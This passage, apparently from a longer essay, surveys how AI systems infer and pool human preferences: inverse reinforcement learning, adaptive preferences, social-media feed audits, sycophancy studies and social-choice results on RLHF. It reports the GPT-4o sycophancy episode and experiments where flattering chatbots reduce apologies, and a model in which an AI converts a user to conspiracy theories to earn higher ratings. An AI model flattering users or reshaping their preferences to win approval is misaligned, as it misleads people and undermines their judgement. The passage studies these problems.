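In practice the two sides are closer than their arguments suggest. Tan and colleagues accept that a good assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, and Harsanyi used a moral principle to exclude malice. The two sides disagree about what to do when a principle and a preference conflict. The charge of imposing values is most convincing when the principle concerns how someone runs her own life, because she will bear most of the consequences and usually knows more about it than whoever wrote the principle. The charge is much weaker when the principle concerns what people owe each other. If Ben wants the assistant to keep quiet about Chloe's deadline and Chloe wants the reminder, one of them will be disappointed whatever the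 assistant does, and asking again what they prefer won't settle who that should be.

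## Do choices and ratings show what people want?

Whichever principles an AI system follows, it has to infer what people prefer from what they do and say. The accuracy of these inferences matters most for the simplest position, adding up everyone's preferences, because the total can't be better than the estimates. The more misleading people's choices and ratings are, the stronger the case for correcting them or for aiming at something else.

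### One choice and two opposite goals

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out some of the first methods. These methods assume that a person does whatever best serves her goals, then describe every set of goals that would explain her behaviour. There are always many such sets. If Ana cared about nothing, any action would be as good as any other, so even that explanation would fit whatever she did. The methods need a further rule to choose between explanations, such as picking the goals for which her actual behaviour is better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

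Watching Ana in more situations would rule out some of these explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that further observation can't remove. It arises because people make mistakes. They split a person into a goal, R, and a planner, p, which is whatever turns her goal into actions, including all her biases. Her behaviour, π, is the result:

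p(R) = π

A machine can observe only π, and it has to work out both p and R. Suppose Ana always picks the brief summary over the detailed one. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Value of brief | Value of detailed | How Ana chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants brevity | 1 | 0 | Picks what she values most | Brief |
| She wants detail | 0 | 1 | Picks what she values least | Brief |

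The two explanations assign Ana opposite goals but predict the same choice every morning, so another year of data wouldn't help us tell which is right. We can construct such a pair for any behaviour, because reversing both a person's goal and the way she pursues it leaves her choices unchanged.

The second explanation is silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the silly explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

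Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the truth. One is that Ana has no goals and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only goal is to do exactly what she does, in which case she has never made a mistake. The true explanation has to include how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would include thousands of details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the truth is more complex than the absurd explanations, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation, but their argument is plausible.

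People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as sensible behaviour. A machine that asks Ana what she wants still needs them, since her answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

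Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Others are controversial, such as assumptions about whether an addict's purchases are mistakes. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational even in simple choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

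Developers already make an assumption of this kind when they train reward models, because the formula that links scores to comparisons treats people's mistakes as random. If Ana picks the brief summary on nine mornings out of ten, the formula gives that summary a lead of about 2.2 points, whether she prefers brevity or reads the short version out of habit and regrets it later. It therefore scores a mistake that someone makes regularly as a strong preference.

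### Learning to want less

People can also choose consistently, mean what they say, and still want less than they would in better circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster made this problem famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that this kind of change happens without the person noticing, unlike deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian has no reason to give him any. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so Elster doubts that his contentment can justify leaving him without them.

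Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said that their health was poor or indifferent. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were so much healthier. Women in their position had learnt not to think of their health as something to complain about. If a clinic had used an AI system to assign appointments according to these answers, it would have treated about 19 widowers for every widow, assuming equal numbers of each.

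Adding up preferences makes this worse, because a person who has learnt to expect little is satisfied with little. Suppose that a clinic visit is worth 2 points to a resigned widow and 8 to a widower who is no sicker but is used to being looked after. He would get the visit under a rule that maximises the total. She may not get priority under maximin either, like the cheerful disabled man in Sen's example.

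Supporters of informed preferences would ask whether the widow would feel differently if she knew more. People sometimes do. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy, because they had never known anything else. After the programme encouraged them to meet and discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from health workers. They changed partly because they learned what other people had, and partly because they learned that they could ask for it together.

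Facts are less likely to help a woman who knows that she is ill but believes that her husband's health matters more. Her mistake, if it is one, is about her own worth, and correcting it requires a moral judgement, just as filtering out malicious preferences does. Giving people information can also be useless or cruel if nothing else changes. A woman who learns that a treatment exists in a city she can't reach may only become unhappier.

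The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that calling someone's preference adaptive can be disrespectful. Suppose a woman gives her husband and sons the best food and eats what is left. An outsider may conclude that she thinks she deserves less. But she may know that she is hungry, and may have decided that keeping her husband's goodwill is the best protection she can get for herself and her children. If so, she has reasoned well about bad options, and the outsider has mistaken a problem with her circumstances for a defect in her thinking. Khader still uses the idea of adaptive preferences, but only for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions which made flourishing difficult, and that the person would probably change if conditions improved. She also wants outsiders to work this out with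 the people concerned, because those people know their own options.

Khader's argument is a strong reason not to overrule the woman. An AI system that withheld food from her sons because it had classified her preferences as adaptive would insult her and might put her in danger. The argument is a much weaker reason to take her contentment as proof that she has enough. If she chose well from bad options, the obvious response is to give her better ones and see what she chooses. But a system that only predicts her choices among her current options isn't designed to do that.

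### What people click on

Wealthy people with plenty of options can also make choices that don't reflect what they want, for instance when they scroll through social media. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's main feed showed people what they wanted in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage with them. This treats engagement as a revealed preference.

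In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and installed an extension in their browsers. It collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them. Comparing the two feeds separates the algorithm's effect from people's decisions about whom to follow.

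These are the algorithm's effects compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally varied:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and these made readers feel worse about their opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement and stated preferences therefore conflicted for political tweets, although they narrowly agreed for tweets as a whole. The audit shows that clicks can be misleading on a subject where mistakes have wide effects, but not that they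 are worthless as evidence.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People's stated preferences were a better guide to what they wanted to read, which was tweets by people who agreed with them. However, the twenty tweets may not have included polite posts from opponents that readers would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

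A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares the feed with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. It studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the posts in their feeds according to 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and the researchers compared the results with how participants ranked the same values for themselves. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. Participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

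Likes and shares were much better evidence of people's values than replies were. Correlations between people's values and the posts they liked and shared ranged from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested that explanation with an experiment, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

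### What people rate highly

Chatbot developers can ask people directly which answers they like, which should avoid some of the problems with clicks but not all of them, as OpenAI found in April 2025. An update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

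OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

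This is OpenAI's own early account of an update that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. User feedback also helped expose the problem, as early usage and users' reactions convinced the company within two days of the release that the model was misbehaving. People disapproved of the model's overall behavior even though they had approved of individual answers.

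Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that flattery wins approval. The largest is reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions in a separate collection, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

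The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they described a real quarrel of their own to a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. The figures below are the effects of supportive replies relative to critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

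| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read critical replies from a chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. Yet people rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Training a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic, and people would feel better served by it but be less likely to apologise.

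The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live experiment, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore arise because people dislike being condemned, not because they like being flattered. The harsh criticism may also explain some of the effect on apologies, by making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. The researchers tested models available in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

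*ELEPHANT*, a test of social sycophancy, gave models both sides of the same moral conflict. *When the market asks no price* reports that the models told both people they were right in 48% of cases. If Ben and Chloe each complained to such a model about the other, it would often tell both of them they were right. They might both give their answers a thumbs-up, although the two answers could hardly both be good advice.

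*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that even training a model to sound kind can have this effect. The researchers asked the original models and their warmer versions the same questions, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Errors that a model made both times were ordinary mistakes, while errors that it made only with the remark showed how often it gave in to the user.

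### When an AI changes what people want

An AI system could get good ratings by changing what people want, as well as by giving them what they already want, such as flattery. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard reinforcement learning model, in which one fixed reward function scores every action, to cover this. In the extended model, the score also depends on θ, the person's state of mind at the time, which the AI's actions can alter.

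In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates conspiracy theories at first and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system shows him one every round and scores it by what he wants at that moment, its total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system planning for three or more rounds therefore scores highest by converting him. Before his conversion, Bob would have wanted the system never to do this, although afterwards he wants it to keep showing him the theories.

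Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble this case, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is more like letting the person judge at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. That creates an even stronger incentive to influence people, because their earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand sycophancy, since the model's answer can affect the rater's judgement of it.

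Scoring everything by a person's original preferences also has faults, though it seems safer. If Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system guided by his original ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it for life, however miserable he became.

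Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Whose preferences score the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores everything they wanted before |
| The person at the start | Resists any change of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives no credit for helping them develop further |
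| The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves their preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often allows the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the version |
| Every possible version, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often allows the AI to do almost nothing |

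The designer's version includes proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, so idealising people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem. The last rule, one of the researchers' own, permits an AI to influence someone only if none of their possible future selves would object. It requires leaving Bob alone, which seems right, but in many other cases it would rule out teaching, therapy and most useful advice, since someone who could become a conspiracy theorist might object to a good education.

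We can't use the mathematics alone to decide which preferences should win, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. Suppose that Bob hates exercise, and an AI coach gets him through a miserable first week, after which he loves it. His scores could still be −100 and then +100, but most people would now side with the later Bob because of how he changed and what he changed into. Exercise makes him healthier, he can see what the coach is doing, and he can stop if he wants to.

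People sometimes leave instructions about their own future preferences. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this instruction and order fast food. Holding her to the earlier request for an hour seems reasonable if she has had a hard day, but not if she has thought it over for a month. But if the assistant has spent that month soothing her worries about her health, because she gives better ratings when she is relaxed, her new request is poor evidence that she should have the food. Designers therefore have a reason to record how a system has influenced someone, so that it doesn't treat preferences it produced as independent support for what it did.

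All these examples are thought experiments with invented numbers, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't measure how often real systems change people's preferences. The evidence from social media is mixed. Readers in the Twitter audit felt worse about their political opponents right after reading tweets the algorithm picked, but experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

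### Better measurement

People who favour preference satisfaction can accept nearly all of this evidence and conclude instead that developers should measure preferences better. Thermometers gave poor readings for a long time, and physicists responded by building better ones. On this view, clicks and thumbs-up buttons are crude measures that developers trust too much. A machine should combine several kinds of evidence, allow for people's known biases, and remain uncertain about what they want, as Russell's assistance games require.

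This response answers the social media audits well. Epstein and colleagues found that likes and shares match people's values much better than replies do, so X could improve its feed by giving replies less weight. Asking people what they want to see would help with political tweets. The response also works fairly well for the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI already had better evidence from its expert testers, and it has since promised to block a release on such evidence even when users' ratings look good. A properly uncertain machine would have treated a sudden rise in approval after an increase in flattery as suspicious.

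The experiments on sycophancy are harder to answer in this way. A developer could ask people a month later how their quarrels turned out, which would be better than asking straight after the conversation. But the people who most need a better measurement may be unable to supply it, because someone who never apologised and lost a friend may still believe that the friend was to blame and that the chatbot was fair.

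Long-term measures can also create new problems. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage tricks that please users only briefly. YouTube looked into longer planning for much the same reason, since clickbait erodes users' trust in a site. But Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon also gives a system more time to change people and benefit from the change. Bob's system had no incentive to convert him until it could plan three rounds ahead.

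Uncertainty doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, either. Suppose a machine starts out giving a 50% probability to Ana wanting brevity and choosing what she wants, and 50% to her wanting detail and choosing the opposite. Both explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for a thousand mornings won't change those probabilities. Russell's argument about the off switch already assumes that people's actions roughly serve their goals, which is so reasonable that needing to assume it is hardly an objection. The difficulty is with assumptions that people reject, such as the assumption that an addict's purchases or a resigned woman's modest requests show what they really want. An uncertain machine can act cautiously until somebody decides whether they do, but observing the addict or the woman further won't settle the question.

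Better measurement can't solve the problem of preferences that an AI has changed. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI has perfect information about what Bob wants now and what he would want after every possible change, but that information doesn't determine which of those preferences it should follow. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences either. A perfectly accurate survey in Singur might have found that the widows sincerely wanted very little treatment. A clinic could examine them and treat those who were ill, but it would then be acting on their interests rather than their stated preferences, and it would still need to ask them first, as Khader reminds us.

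## What pooled feedback does to average and minority users

Even if every comparison accurately showed what one person preferred, unaffected by flattery, habit or resignation, a model trained on millions of them could still satisfy people less on average than another model would. Pooling feedback works more like holding an election than adding up preferences, because it is better at recording which option each person prefers than how much they care.

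### How a reward model counts votes

Researchers call the formula that links a reward model's scores to people's comparisons the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the predicted chance that a person prefers *y* to *z* is

σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

When raters really disagree, there may be no scores that fit all their comparisons, and the best fit is a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this compromise ranks answers by their Borda count. We can find an answer's Borda count by adding up points from people's rankings or by measuring how often it beats an alternative drawn at random from the same set.

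The proof is short. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. If the model predicts too few wins for *y*, raising r(*y*) improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering r(*y*) does. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every answer

average of σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) over all *z* = share of comparisons that *y* wins.

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(*y*) for every answer, if we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a draw. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 to rank players in a tournament, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

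We can check this with the office of five, where three people rank the brief summary first, then the mixed one, then the detailed one, and the other two rank them mixed, detailed, brief.

| Summary | Wins against brief | Wins against mixed | Wins against detailed | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

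The mixed summary gets the highest score, although three people out of five prefer the brief one. The model predicts from these scores that 58% of people would choose mixed over brief, but only 40% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of summaries, and finds the result counterintuitive. But the result has some merit, since nobody ranks the mixed summary last and two people rank the brief one last. Borda favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which can protect a minority from an answer it hates.

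The same tendency can favour answers that no user strongly prefers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
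| Wants short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons and ranks first, even though it has the lowest average value of the three. The last step of RLHF trains the model towards higher-scoring answers, so if developers apply that training strongly, even this small lead can result in a model that writes mostly medium summaries.

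### Real training data

The proof assumes that the developer knows how people would divide on every pair of answers and can set each answer's score independently. In practice, people compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and a reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

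Some developers also reduce several raters' labels to a majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority, instead of by Borda, and the brief summary would win in the office example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows majorities anyway if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to what pooling tends to do, but it doesn't describe every reward model.

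Borda counts also depend on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose the office's training data contained four slightly different wordings of the brief summary instead of one. Each would win 54% of its comparisons, against 52% for the mixed summary, so the brief summary would now rank first even though nobody's preferences had changed. This matters for language models because they often produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues discuss a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the data, but a developer who uses it has to decide when two answers count as similar.

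Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of four replies, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda ranked the third reply highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average. A modest change in how often each reply served as an alternative changed Borda's winner. These reversals can therefore occur in real survey data, although the survey didn't test a chatbot.

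### When a weak majority outvotes a strong minority

Pooling can also go wrong when there are only two answers, and so no compromise for the Borda count to rank first. Suppose a system has to give everyone either answer *x* or answer *y*.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of *x* | Utility of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

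Adding up preferences clearly favours *y*. Now suppose that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities, so that the chance of choosing *x* is

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(*x*) − u(*y*))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Researchers call it a temperature, although a higher β means less noise.

| β | Majority users choose *x* | Minority users choose *x* | All comparisons won by *x* |
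|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |

When choices are noisy, the majority picks *x* only slightly more often than *y* because its preference is weak, so *y* wins. As people choose more reliably, a utility difference of 0.1 starts to produce choices similar to those from a difference of 1. Above a β of about 16, the reward model scores *x* higher, which gives users about half the average utility they could have had and the minority nothing.

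### Distortion

Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of loss with a ratio called distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied it to training on human feedback. For a given population of users, the ratio is

average utility of the best possible policy / average utility of the policy the method produces,

where a policy is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. With a β of 20, pooling in the example above has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9. A method's distortion is the worst ratio it can have for any population, even with unlimited data. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and everyone has the same β.

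Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 10 when β is 20. To see why, suppose that 43% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 57% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer wins half of its comparisons, because nearly all of the first group and about 12% of the second choose it. Every other pair also splits evenly, since everyone values the two answers equally. All the data look like coin tosses, so no method can tell which answer is special. But it is worth 0.43 on average and the others about 0.06, so a guess among many answers will usually deliver only 13% of what was possible. Making the second group's preference weaker and the first group smaller brings the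 ratio closer to 10.

Asking each user for several comparisons could help in principle, because a method could then detect that the same people keep choosing the special answer. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to a broad class of methods that don't favour an answer if it loses to every other answer by majority vote. This class includes RLHF.

The table shows their results for two training methods. The last column takes into account the usual limit on how far training may move a model from its original behaviour.

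| Method | Distortion without the restriction | Distortion with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |

The exponential result for RLHF comes from populations like this one. Almost everyone values answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, while a tiny minority values *b* at 1 and the others at 0. The original model almost never gives answer *c*, and the restriction stops training from changing this, so only the order of *a* and *b* matters. If nearly all the data compare *a* or *b* with *c* rather than with each other, and β is 10, a minority of two people in 10,000 is enough to make *b* beat *c* slightly more often than *a* does. RLHF then favours *b*, although *a* is worth about 500 times as much on average.

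### Training without a single score

Remi Munos and colleagues developed Nash learning from human feedback, which avoids turning comparisons into scores. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins a round when a person prefers its answer to the other player's. The aim of training is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average.

In the office of five, that policy always gives the brief summary, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. Ana, Ben and Chloe's majorities ran in a circle, so no summary beat both others and the policy would give each one a third of the time. Such circles may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that they become almost certain as the number of raters grows, though the proof concerns general preferences without any shared pattern.

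The guarantee for Nash learning follows from a simple inequality. With a β of 20, the chance that a person prefers *x* to *y* is never more than

½ + 5 × u(*x*) − ½ × u(*y*).

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, so 5 times its average utility must be at least half the highest average utility of any policy. The highest average utility is therefore at most 10 times the Nash policy's, which matches the lower limit on this ratio for any method.

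Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the example with two answers. When β is 20, it also picks *x*, because *x* wins 53% of comparisons. It makes the best possible use of comparisons in the worst case, but it can't recover information the comparisons don't contain.

### What the bounds say about real systems

A distortion of 10 means that some population would get only a tenth of the best possible average utility, but ordinary users may lose less. Gölz and colleagues suggest judging what β might be in practice by how often people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite. If this happens 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best possible average. Gölz and colleagues call this quite reasonable for a worst case. In the example with two answers, pooling picks the right one at a similar level of noise.

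The exponential result for RLHF is also less alarming than it first looked. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace it to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gave before RLHF. If the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has a distortion proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. Distortion grows with the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers could reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train.

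All these results treat one question at a time and assume that training can choose the best policy for it. A deployed model learns from millions of questions, and what it learns from one affects its answers to others. Developers also train models on written principles and on tasks with checkable answers. We therefore can't use the bounds to estimate how satisfied a chatbot's average user is. They do show that a high win rate doesn't prove high average satisfaction, and the same is true on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, so the top model may not be the most useful on average.

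### Learning what each group wants

Even a policy with no distortion could fail some people badly, because distortion measures only the average. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out that a single reward model trained on several groups' feedback fits an average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They prove that the gap between the model's scores and a group's own has a minimum size, which grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. This limit is hardly surprising, since one set of scores can't agree with two groups that want opposite things.

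Their solution has two parts. The first sorts users into groups without being told who belongs where:

1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the users assigned to it, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

The second part trains the language model by applying maximin to groups. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest current reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

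In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices, and how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

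| Training | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Win rate for A | Win rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward, A twice as large | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward, A six times as large | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward, A ten times as large | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60% |

Once A was twice as large as B, the single reward model predicted B's choices no better than chance, and B liked the trained model less than the original. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups well, with almost no loss for A. But it was tested with groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where its advantage for B is 8 points. The test also used only 50 questions and no human raters.

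Later work suggests that MaxMin-RLHF struggles when minorities are small, which is when they most need it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method served a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and that the minority needed about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority. This may be because a separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore lets the groups' models share what they learn about answers in general. Another successor, *MPO* (2025), combines models already trained for different preferences instead of training a new one for the worst-off group.

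*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) again found that averaging disadvantages minority groups, and it recommends keeping their preferences separate when training reward models. Like the earlier experiments, it used controlled data and groups fixed in advance. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning are more explicit about how they combine preferences, but some links to social choice theory aren't yet settled practice.

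### What protecting the worst-off group costs

MaxMin-RLHF did the majority little harm in these experiments, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose that 99% of users value answer *x* at 0.9 and *y* at 0.3, while the other 1% value *x* at 0.2 and *y* at 0.3. Maximin picks *y* because the worst-off group then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, but the average falls from 0.89 to 0.30. A few people can impose a loss like this on everyone else more often when a developer recognises smaller groups.

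Maximin also needs information that comparisons don't provide. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores can change which group is worst off, but it doesn't change the predicted comparisons, which depend only on the gaps between scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 with 5 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| *y* | 1 | 1 | 6 |

With the original scores, the lowest value is 0 for *x* and 1 for *y*, so maximin picks *y*. With the added points, the lowest value is 3 for *x* and 1 for *y*, so it picks *x*. Both sets of scores predict the same comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem. They conclude that a single model should maximise the average, which rules out maximin and the Nash product.

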